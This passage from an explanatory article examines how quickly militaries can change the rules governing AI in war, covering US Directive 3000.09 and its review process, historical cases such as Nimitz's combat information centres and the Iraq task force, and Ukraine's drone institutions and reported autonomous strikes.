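# How quickly militaries can change their command and oversight of AI in wartime

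## What a military changes when it changes its oversight of AI

Militaries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, suggest targets, steer weapons and, increasingly, run staff work through software agents. Rules for these uses cover who has to approve a system, how much testing it needs and what a person must decide before anyone fires. War strains these rules because the technology and the enemy may both change within weeks, while a defence ministry usually revises its regulations over years. Soldiers, lawyers and scholars disagree about how fast a military can revise its rules in wartime and whether its units then behave differently.

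Militaries in two recent wars have used AI to help identify targets. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes Ukrainian forces using it to turn sensor and signal data into targeting suggestions. The paper also describes two Israeli systems. Gospel combines data from drones, satellites and sensors for the commanders who choose targets, and Lavender looks for patterns of behaviour that might mark a person as a combatant. The rules governing such systems are often secret, but the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, styled the Department of War since September 2025) publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons in full, so American oversight is the easiest to examine.

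### Command and oversight

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. Oversight arrangements are the rules, approvals, reviews, tests, records and offices that a military uses to govern what its AI systems may do. For example, a colonel exercises command by ordering a strike, while the office that tested the colonel's targeting software a year earlier and the regulation that required the test are part of oversight.

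A military can change its command of AI without changing its oversight, or the reverse. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want it to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The headquarters would change who leads, trains and equips drone forces, but it would not by itself change what a drone may attack.

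Accounts differ on what the law requires for such a reorganisation. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, and that only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. According to the planners' memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

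The new command would count as innovation, which is a larger change in how a force fights or is organised, often begun in peacetime. Adaptation is a change made during a war in response to what the force learns from it, such as a brigade rewriting its drone procedures after a bad week. Some changes are hard to classify. The Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, the year of a war with Iran, but a Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the edition came from a "multi-year process" that drew on exercises and wargames. The statement appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

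### The layers, from slowest to fastest

States can change treaties only by agreeing with one another. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few objectors can hold up an agreement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations still disagreed sharply when the convention's expert group met in March 2026, in the third year of its current mandate. The existing law of war applies in the meantime.

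A statute needs both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature. Congress usually makes such changes in the annual defence authorisation act, so they tend to come once a year. So far it has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three such laws: one requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive on autonomous weapons, another requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of those weapons through 2029, and the latest requires notice of any waiver. The act for fiscal year 2026 also created the AI Futures Steering Committee, which LawAI describes as a group of senior officials charged with preparing the department for advanced AI.

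Legislators have proposed going further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a June 2026 committee text that would write the Pentagon's review process into law and require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system.

A department directive ranks below statute and is a standing order to the whole Pentagon. The under secretary for policy's office originated the current text of Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", and the deputy secretary approved it in January 2023. Changing a directive requires no vote, though a president can speed up the process. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary 90 days from 5 June 2026 to issue an update. There were no public reports of a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is the one to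 study.

The secretary can also act by memorandum. Some memos have immediate consequences. One created a new office to manage unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). Others carry less weight, such as the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of Pentagon AI projects for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, says the guidelines are a memo, "so it's not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She says officials understood that the guidelines were important, but they were not rules.

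Doctrine is published guidance on how forces should plan and fight. It is authoritative, but commanders apply it with judgement. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior US military officer, publishes joint doctrine, and the services write their own. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 replaced an edition published about nineteen months earlier, in September 2024. The Pentagon did not announce the approval or the text. According to NDTV, the new edition describes current practice as having a person start each action, and it anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring."

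Acquisition and testing rules decide what evidence a system needs before troops get it. Responsibility for these rules is split among the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, the director of operational testing, the chief information officer and the services. The secretary can override their routines quickly. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and approvers are to issue interim approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use, which is good evidence that the layers are separate. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues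 ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the secretary had reissued the memo by 10 November.

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. In the American system, the secretary of defense approves the standing rules. A commander who wants more latitude asks superiors for it, but can usually tighten the rules with an order of their own, which may go out the same day.

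Contract terms and software settings can change fastest. The buyer and the supplier can amend a contract whenever they agree, but a supplier may have limits of its own. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 now gives suppliers less leverage. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets it to mean that a company cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns.

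A setting might be the confidence score at which a program flags a target, the edge of a search area, or a button that an operator must press. An engineer can change it in minutes. For weapons, though, Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, so a quick edit can require a military to go back through a slower layer.

### Three uses of AI

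How many of these layers apply depends on what the AI is for. A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. People still disagree about the term, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A software agent carries out a series of tasks on a network, with some freedom to choose the steps. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that it was building a network of such agents to help commanders with battle management and targeting.

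| Layer | Decision support | Autonomous weapons | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and statute | The law of war governs any resulting attack; the duty to review the software itself is unsettled | Law of war, legal review, notices and reports to Congress | The law of war governs any resulting attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply unless the software is part of a weapon system | Applies | Does not apply to non-weapons or to cyber tools |
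| Doctrine | Joint targeting doctrine | Joint targeting doctrine, plus tactics for the weapon | Joint targeting doctrine, if the agent handles targets |
| Acquisition and testing | Software and network approvals | Weapon testing and safety review | Software and network approvals |
| Rules of engagement and orders | Bind the commander who acts on the advice | Bind whoever authorises or operates the weapon | Bind the commander who acts on the output |
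| Contract and settings | Supplier's terms, thresholds for flagging a target | Limits on area, time and target type | Permissions: what the agent may do without asking |

Decision-support software can shape hundreds of strikes without counting as a weapon, which leaves a legal gap. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review new weapons for legality, and Trabucco and Larsen treat it as an open question whether that duty covers software that only advises.

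If an AI agent picked a target and passed it straight to a missile battery, with no operator choosing in between, the agent and battery together would seem to meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, even if the agent's own paperwork classified it as something else. This is an inference from the definitions, because the directive, written in 2023, does not mention agents.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

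The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. People call this having a human "in the loop" because a person must start each action. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can pick its own targets while a person monitors it and can stop it, so the human is "on the loop." Other autonomous weapons don't need a person to select their targets or supervise them.

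A general rule requires all of them to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, no single level suits every weapon and setting. The primer explains that judgement means human involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control. Other clauses require the people who authorise or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

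The directive therefore contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then head of the office responsible for the policy, told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be accurate, but a practice that rests on doctrine and orders can end without anyone amending the directive.

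For weapons that can select their own targets, the directive adds a senior review in two rounds.

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. They check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intends, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and limits the likelihood and the consequences of failure. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
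2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place. Plans no longer suffice. The three look for test results under realistic conditions, trained operators, a way to monitor the weapon in service, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A working group of staff from the relevant offices prepares the file. The weapon goes back through both rounds of approval if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved.

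Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and the third is supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles. The second and third kinds are exempt only if they engage objects and not people. The fourth is autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. All four still require ordinary testing and legal review.

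In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers only that review, so the general rule on human judgement and the testing requirements still apply, at least formally. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the 2026 act requires the secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

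Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review process works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed.

### Measuring a change

Speed here can mean time to issue or time to take effect. Time to issue runs from when a need is recognised, or an order to act is given, until a rule is signed. Time to take effect runs from the signing until units change their behaviour.

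The first clock has an unusually clear starting point in NSPM-11, though a critic could say that the need for a new directive was plain long before the president signed it. For the second clock, the effective date printed on a document can be misleading. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer approved an instruction on 31 August 2026 and that it took effect on 8 September. Among other things, it requires a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. The instruction took legal effect in eight days, but programming teams probably began to work that way on different dates in different offices.

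A change loosens oversight if it lets a system do more, or reach troops sooner, with fewer checks, and tightens it if it adds a check, a limit or a record. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that he fears the coming revision of the directive will speed up fielding, compress testing and leave commanders and operators less room to use their judgement.

Many documents tighten oversight in some ways and loosen it in others. The counter-drone memo, for instance, adds paperwork, but much of it falls on whoever rejects a request, who must provide a signed explanation. Counting the memo's new requirements would therefore wrongly suggest that it tightens oversight overall. Tighter rules also don't guarantee tighter practice. An extra approval step achieves little if the person at the screen is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

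### A drone that loses its radio link

In an invented case, a unit flies small attack drones with target-recognition software. The operator watches the video, marks a vehicle and confirms the attack. When the enemy jams the radio link, the drone turns back. The unit is losing most of its sorties this way and wants the drone to carry on and attack.

Suppose first that the operator has marked a particular truck, the link drops, and the drone only homes in on that truck. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, the drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target, so the change needs no senior review. An engineer changes the lost-link setting, with the supplier's help if the contract restricts access to the code. The service tests the modified software, has lawyers review the change, records why it is exempt from senior review, and retrains the operators. The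 commander checks the rules of engagement and issues an order on where crews may use the new mode. Treaties, statutes, the directive and joint doctrine do not change.

Now suppose the unit wants the drone to search the area after the link drops and attack any tank of a certain model. The directive explicitly states that a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group", so no operator has selected the target and the weapon has become autonomous. The exemptions for supervised weapons do not apply, because nobody can supervise a drone that is out of contact and this one is attacking, not defending. Neither the unit's commander nor the four-star combatant commander above can approve the change. The directive requires combatant commanders to make sure that forces do not modify weapons in this way without specific approval. The request has to go to Washington for both rounds of review,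 or to the deputy secretary for a waiver.

The design would also have to change. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. Without a link to the operator, it must be built to break off when it reaches a set time limit or boundary.

The text of the directive could also stay the same in this second version, since it already provides for such weapons and sets the conditions they must meet. A statute could change that. The Senate committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, which would be hard to do with a drone no one can contact. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for its first five years. The bill would also require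 "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal use. Because of the "or", an officer who approved the search area in advance might claim to have complied.

Some strikes are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. For example, an operator marks one tank in a column, the link drops, the column scatters into a wood, and four minutes later the drone finds a tank of the same model. Nobody can be sure it is the same tank. The longer the drone flies alone, the weaker the claim that a person chose its target, but the directive sets no time limit after which a semi-autonomous weapon counts as autonomous. The drone's own limit on how long it can continue alone may be a single value in a settings file.

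## The view that war makes militaries change quickly

A unit can change its practice in an afternoon if one value in a settings file can decide how long a drone hunts on its own. A more ambitious claim is that war makes whole militaries change quickly, including their doctrine, organisation and chains of authority. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general who has studied the subject for two decades, makes a careful version of this claim in *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, a speech from early 2025. He describes adaptation as a cycle in which a force watches its surroundings, forms a view of what is likely to succeed there, changes to fit that view, passes on what it has learned, measures the results and starts again. He says technology and recent wars have "sped this process up to historically unprecedented speeds," and cites Oleksandra Molloy's study of drones in Ukraine, which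 puts the innovation cycle there at between a week and about three months.

Pentagon leaders want the same pace without waiting for a major war. In November 2025 Hegseth renamed the department's buying process the Warfighting Acquisition System and set up a Wartime Production Unit. He applied similar thinking to AI in his 2026 orders.

### Why war should speed things up

One of the argument's four premises is that combat exposes mistakes that exercises miss. Ryan quotes a 2009 Australian Army publication, which held that soldiers come to understand a battlefield only through "physical interaction with the problem." This premise depends on honest reporting. Ryan notes that the Russian army usually replaces or punishes officers who seem to have failed, which gives them a reason to hide what went wrong. He also concedes that the US Army, which had adapted successfully before its 1991 victory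 over Iraq, was slow to recognise changed circumstances after it captured Baghdad in 2003.

On this view, the danger of defeat also overrides internal resistance. In peacetime an official can block a new method for years without doing much harm, but in a losing war the harm is obvious. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He adds that international law will always clash with that instinct to some extent. A threat to survival therefore weakens objections to reckless changes as well as to sensible ones.

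Leaders can also reassign authority by order, without a vote or a new budget. For example, *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes Svod, a Russian system that combines data from drones, sensors and battlefield reports so that lower-level commanders can act faster. Military analysts trace it partly to Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions in individual engagements. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, also intends to give commanders the resources and "freedom of action" they need, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Leadership Principles of the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*. Project Ploughshares warns that when many networked units share a decision, it becomes harder to say who was responsible for it.

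Finally, engineers can change software in days. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that a drone that follows an operator's chosen target and one that finds its own can use the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in software. But checking new software takes longer than writing it, so the premise is much weaker when applied to how quickly anyone can gain confidence in the code. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, points out that certifiers approve a weapon under specified conditions at one point in time. Their approval means less if the weapon keeps learning afterwards.

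### Nimitz and the combat information centre

The US Navy's campaign around Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, is the oldest of the usual examples and probably the best documented. Marines landed on 7 August 1942. The next night, off Savo Island, a Japanese force surprised the ships protecting them and sank four heavy cruisers. Four more major night battles followed before the campaign ended. Hone (2017) argues in *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* that historians have overlooked how much the American admirals experimented in these battles. Norman Scott drilled his ships in a single line with destroyers at both ends, and won. Daniel Callaghan used a similar line a month later but had no time to rehearse. His force broke up in a close-range melee and he was killed, although the Japanese did not get through to bombard the airfield.

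Hone thinks the ships' radar and other sources could have given commanders a clear picture of these battles. But every report went to the captain, who had to combine them in his head while his ship was under fire. At Pearl Harbor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, and his staff read the reports of each action and recognised the problem. In November 1942 Nimitz issued Tactical Bulletin 4TB-42, which ordered every ship to establish a combat information centre, where a team would receive, combine and assess information from all sources.

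The bulletin explained what the centre was for but not how to arrange or run it. Hone considers the omission deliberate, because it set off dozens of experiments at once and let ships copy what worked. It also suited a fleet whose ships had very different jobs. Naval History and Heritage Command's *CIC Combat Information Center Yesterday Today* describes carriers using their centres mainly to control aircraft and air defence, while destroyers concentrated on guns, torpedoes and submarines.

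One useful model came from the destroyer *Fletcher*. During Callaghan's battle her executive officer, Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room, watched the displays and told the captain and the weapons officers what was happening and where to aim. Nimitz and his destroyer commander brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to turn this improvisation into a method. By late 1943 he was back in the combat zone, running a school for captains and their crews. That November, Rear Admiral Stanton Merrill used the centres to coordinate a dispersed force and won the Battle of Empress Augusta Bay. Captain Arleigh Burke's ships sank three destroyers later that month, and he reported, "At no time was there confusion or lack of knowledge."

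The time to issue was therefore between three and four months, counting from the defeat at Savo Island. The time to take effect was about a year if measured to a battle won with the new arrangement, though some ships surely had a working centre much sooner. Standardising the methods took longer. Fleet headquarters issued the U.S. Navy's *CIC Manual* on 7 July 1945, at least twenty months after crews had begun winning battles with the centres.

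Doctrine also changed quickly. In April 1943 Nimitz convened a board to revise the fleet's cruising instructions. The board exceeded its brief and wrote a new tactical manual, PAC-10. The fleet issued it in June, two months after the board convened, which is very fast for doctrine that covers a whole fleet. The manual gave ships a common set of tactics, so that vessels from different commands could meet at sea and fight together without long briefings. This directly addressed a complaint from Guadalcanal that commanders were throwing ships together just before a battle.

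The navy had been preparing to learn like this for decades. Its war college made war games central to its teaching in the 1890s, a torpedo flotilla under William Sims worked out tactics in frequent conferences of captains from 1913, and large exercises between the wars encouraged junior commanders to try new ideas. According to the Pritzker Military Museum & Library's summary, Hone's book *Learning War* argues that the navy built its learning system early in the century and that the later innovations followed from it. Ryan likewise says that the processes and culture of peacetime are the foundation for adapting in war. Scholars who doubt wartime learning make a much stronger version of this argument. At the least, Guadalcanal is evidence about a military that had practised changing, and a less practised one might have drawn the wrong lesson from the same defeats.

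### The task force in Iraq

The next case is closer to present-day targeting because it is about who may approve an attack. From 2003 General Stanley McChrystal commanded the US special operations task force that hunted al-Qaeda's network in Iraq. The network could move its people and change its plans within hours of a raid, while captured documents and phones often waited days for an analyst. McChrystal brought intelligence agencies and field teams together in a daily video conference, and he let subordinates approve many operations that had once needed his approval. By his own later count, the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and about 300 in August 2006.

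Raids increased roughly seventeenfold in two years, and most of that increase did not come from a new statute or weapon. But these are the commander's figures, and they count only raids. They don't show how often a team hit the wrong house, or whether requiring a general's approval had stopped bad raids or only delayed good ones. The task force lost little by dropping the approval if it was a formality, but if it had stopped bad raids, some of the added speed came from giving up a check.

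Delegation worked partly because the people who received the authority also received the information, so an officer in the field could see much of what headquarters saw. A drone's software, by contrast, has only its sensors and training data, and cannot query an analyst about unusual data.

### Ukraine's wartime institutions

While under invasion, Ukraine has founded more military institutions than any other country now using AI in combat. Three of them, Delta, Brave1 and the Unmanned Systems Forces, are often cited.

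Delta is a battle-management system, a shared digital map on which units can see enemy positions, their own forces and drone reports. Volunteers had begun building it years before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and troops relied on it from the first weeks. Ukraine's cabinet formally approved its use in February 2023. Because the system was already working before that decision, it makes no sense here to measure the time from decision to working organisation.

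Brave1 is a government programme that gives grants to defence start-ups and puts their developers in touch with military testers. The government launched it in April 2023, fourteen months into the full-scale war. It's harder to establish when officials decided to create it, so public dates can be used to measure the time to launch from the start of the war, but not from that decision.

The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces for drones, have much better dates.

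| Date in 2024 | Step | Days since the decree |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | President Volodymyr Zelensky signs a decree to start creating the branch | 0 |
| 7 May | Cabinet supports a draft presidential decree on the branch | 91 |
| 10 June | Defence minister appoints Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi as commander | 125 |
| 11 June | Armed forces present the branch in Kyiv | 126 |
| 25 June | A further decree gives the cabinet a month to send parliament its proposals | 140 |
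| 16 September | Zelensky signs the law establishing the branch | 223 |

Zelensky announced the first step in his presidential address *I signed a decree initiating the establishment of a separate branch* (2024). Ukrinform's *Zelensky approves NSDC decision to create Unmanned Systems Forces* gives the date the cabinet acted, and The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law establishing Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* gives the date of the law. The Kyiv Independent's *‘We set a precedent.’ Ukraine officially presents Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) covers the appointment and the presentation.

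The new branch took four months to get a commander and seven to get a law, which is quick for an armed force. Centre UA's *Presidential decree #382/2024 of June 25, 2024* (2024) nevertheless called it a "lengthy process" and pointed out that the president could have sent parliament a bill himself instead of asking the cabinet to propose one. The branch already had a commander and had held a public ceremony two weeks before the president told the cabinet to prepare the legislation, so the law mostly confirmed a branch that already existed.

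Russia followed in the same year, when President Vladimir Putin announced a Russian drone branch, probably to catch up with Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (2024). The institute thought that this quick reorganisation might make Russia's drone units worse. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more hopeful about the Ukrainian version. In *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, it credits the new drone bodies with helping the military absorb rapid innovation.

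In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry also set up the Defense AI Center A1. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* describes its staff collecting complaints from front-line units and building tools that the same units then test in combat, which is close to Ryan's cycle. The leadership has changed too. Mykhailo Fedorov, who founded the Army of Drones project in 2022, became defence minister, and Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*, reports that Fedorov has since started a private venture in military robots.

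Most of these bodies help the armed forces get and use technology, but the cabinet has also changed an approval rule. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine has simplified the regulations governing drones, electronic warfare equipment, and explosives* describes amendments, valid during martial law, to the procedure that gives a new model its official code. After receiving the manufacturer's documents, the defence ministry now has ten working days to process a Ukrainian-made tactical drone. The General Staff no longer has to confirm first that it needs the model, but officials must still verify specifications and test results.

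### The reports of drones that chose their own targets

Soldiers on both sides now routinely use what they call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units fly one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. By American definitions, drones with last-mile autonomy are usually semi-autonomous weapons.

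In a report of 10 June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the magazine *New Scientist* that Ukrainian forces had tested drones with a "Terminator mode" about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters cut their communications, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Nobody could watch through the drones' cameras, so operators flew other drones over afterwards and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

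Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only public evidence of the test, as the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media said in August 2026. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. Kokhanovskyy is a knowledgeable witness, but he has a professional interest in the technology. His claim is plausible but unproven, because nobody has produced video, wreckage or a second witness.

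The best evidence of a drone choosing its own target in this war comes from a Russian attack. On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing drone exploded against an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Hindustan Times, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drones in the group had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators recovered unencrypted computers from two of them and could read the code that specified what the drones had been trained to attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drones towards a petrol station and left the software to find a target, most likely propane tanks. Other specialists can examine this physical evidence, but nothing comparable exists for the Ukrainian test.

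It is hard to settle whether any Ukrainian rule changed before or after the alleged test, partly because accounts of the rules conflict. UNITED24 Media writes that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages, but says in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the prohibition is in an internal instruction and not part of a wider policy. It is also unclear whether the prohibition already applied in mid-2024. A ban on autonomous weapons is difficult to apply without a definition of them, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons systems" and that its military used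 "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

The most detailed Ukrainian text on the subject is a set of guidelines in *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), published by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. Two lawyers from the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces and two academics wrote the guidelines, which are recommended "for study and application" but are not mandatory. Their definition of an autonomous system is close to the American one, and they ask for "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. If an autonomous drone loses its link, it should go into a safe mode, for instance by returning to base or shutting down. If Kokhanovskyy is right, his drones cut the link on purpose and carried on, though the alleged test took place before the guidelines were written in 2025.

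The authors also admit that the armed forces lack clear regulations on using unmanned systems. They were writing more than three years into a war in which drones had become a central weapon. No public account describes a new binding rule that permitted the alleged test, or one that a ministry issued in response. On this evidence, Ukraine's practice may have changed considerably while its formal rules stayed the same.

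Ukrainian officials say that people remain in charge, but they describe different degrees of control. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre, says that a human makes the final decision. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the deputy defence minister also wants a person to make it. In its September 2026 statement, the ministry says only that a human decides to use the technology, which an officer could do without seeing the target.

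### Command changed, and oversight mostly did not

The cases make a strong argument that war can change command quickly. They tell much less about oversight.

| Change | What it did to command | What it did to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Combat information centres | A team assessed reports before they reached the captain | No change to what a ship could attack |
| Iraq task force | Lower-ranking officers could approve more raids | Removed some senior approvals |
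| Delta | Units shared one picture of the battlefield | Added a map of heritage sites for planners |
| Brave1 | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Unmanned Systems Forces | New headquarters for drone units | Gave the branch its own legal department |
| Faster drone approvals | No effect | Removed the statement of need and kept the check on test results |
| Legal guidelines of 2025 | Advised commanders and crews | Recommended checklists, mission logs and human control |

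The combat information centre resembles a modern decision-support system in that both stand between the sensors and the commander and determine what the commander sees first. Nimitz could leave the method to each ship because a lost battle or a confused report would soon reveal a bad centre. An order could similarly tell every unit to keep "appropriate" human judgement over its AI and leave the method to the unit. But a crew that barely checked its targets might still hit plenty of tanks, and its results would give it no reason to copy a more careful crew. An approach that worked so well for tactics could therefore fail for oversight, though this is an inference from the case and not something Hone discusses.

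In Iraq the task force changed who had to approve a raid, a rule that matters for oversight, and required fewer approvals. This supports the premise that leaders can reassign authority by order, but not the broader hope that a military at war will revise its safeguards as fast as its methods.

Ukraine's record is more mixed than either side of the argument usually admits. Institutions that the war produced made real additions to oversight while it was being fought, but these are mostly voluntary and arrived well after the weapons. Within about eighteen months of the new drone branch's presentation, its own lawyers had helped write a checklist that tells crews not to launch until they have confirmed every point or a superior commander has authorised them to go ahead. Delta's heritage map puts a legal precaution inside the software that planners already use, so it is likely to reach more of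 them than a manual would.

Ryan wants militaries to name in advance the failures they will not tolerate, such as the unnecessary death of non-combatants, and he suggests that they may keep some decisions away from AI, including the authority to use lethal force. He also warns against rushing to failure by treating every early lesson as a profound change in warfare. His case for fast adaptation assumes that somebody has already set the limits. Gerald Mako, who wrote the Small Wars Journal article, fears that commanders will first come to see removing the human as a practical necessity, and that formal rules will follow only once the practice is normal, if at all.

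One small Ukrainian example does show combat experience limiting the use of a system. A man the BBC interviewed said his team could switch on automatic fire but had not, because of the risk of hitting its own side. He said the team first needed more feedback from ground forces about when the feature would be safe. The people who could change the setting were close to both the system and the evidence, and the feedback came from the soldiers whom an error would put at risk.

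## The view that command arrangements change slowly even in war

The team that kept its automatic fire switched off could make that choice alone, but most changes to command and oversight need agreement from people who are farther from the fighting, have other work to do and may lose by the change. Many historians and political scientists who study military learning have concluded that large changes come late in a war, often after losses that earlier changes might have prevented. They based their theories on tanks, submarines and counterinsurgency, so applying those theories to AI oversight requires extrapolation.

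### Four theories of wartime change

Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, argues that armies and navies can change how they fight, but that they make their biggest changes in peacetime, when senior officers have years to work out a new way of fighting and promote the younger officers who practise it. In wartime, a force first has to find a new measure of effectiveness, a test of whether its efforts are helping to win. According to military course notes on the book, staffs must then gather information on that measure, and the force must change soon enough to affect the war's outcome.

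One of Rosen's cases is the British army's use of tanks in the First World War. The army had tanks but did not see their strategic value until it began to judge attacks by how many men were lost for a given result. Even then, its doctrine lagged because it had no strong central body to work out how tanks should fight alongside other forces.

On this theory, a headquarters that judges its targeting software by targets produced per day will learn to produce more of them. To improve oversight, it would need another measure, such as the share of proposed targets that turned out to be wrong, and someone to collect the evidence after each strike. These changes are likely to come late, because nobody will start collecting that evidence until someone senior doubts the old measure. Rosen's emphasis on promotion also implies that officers who test and audit AI will have little influence if that work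 doesn't advance their careers.

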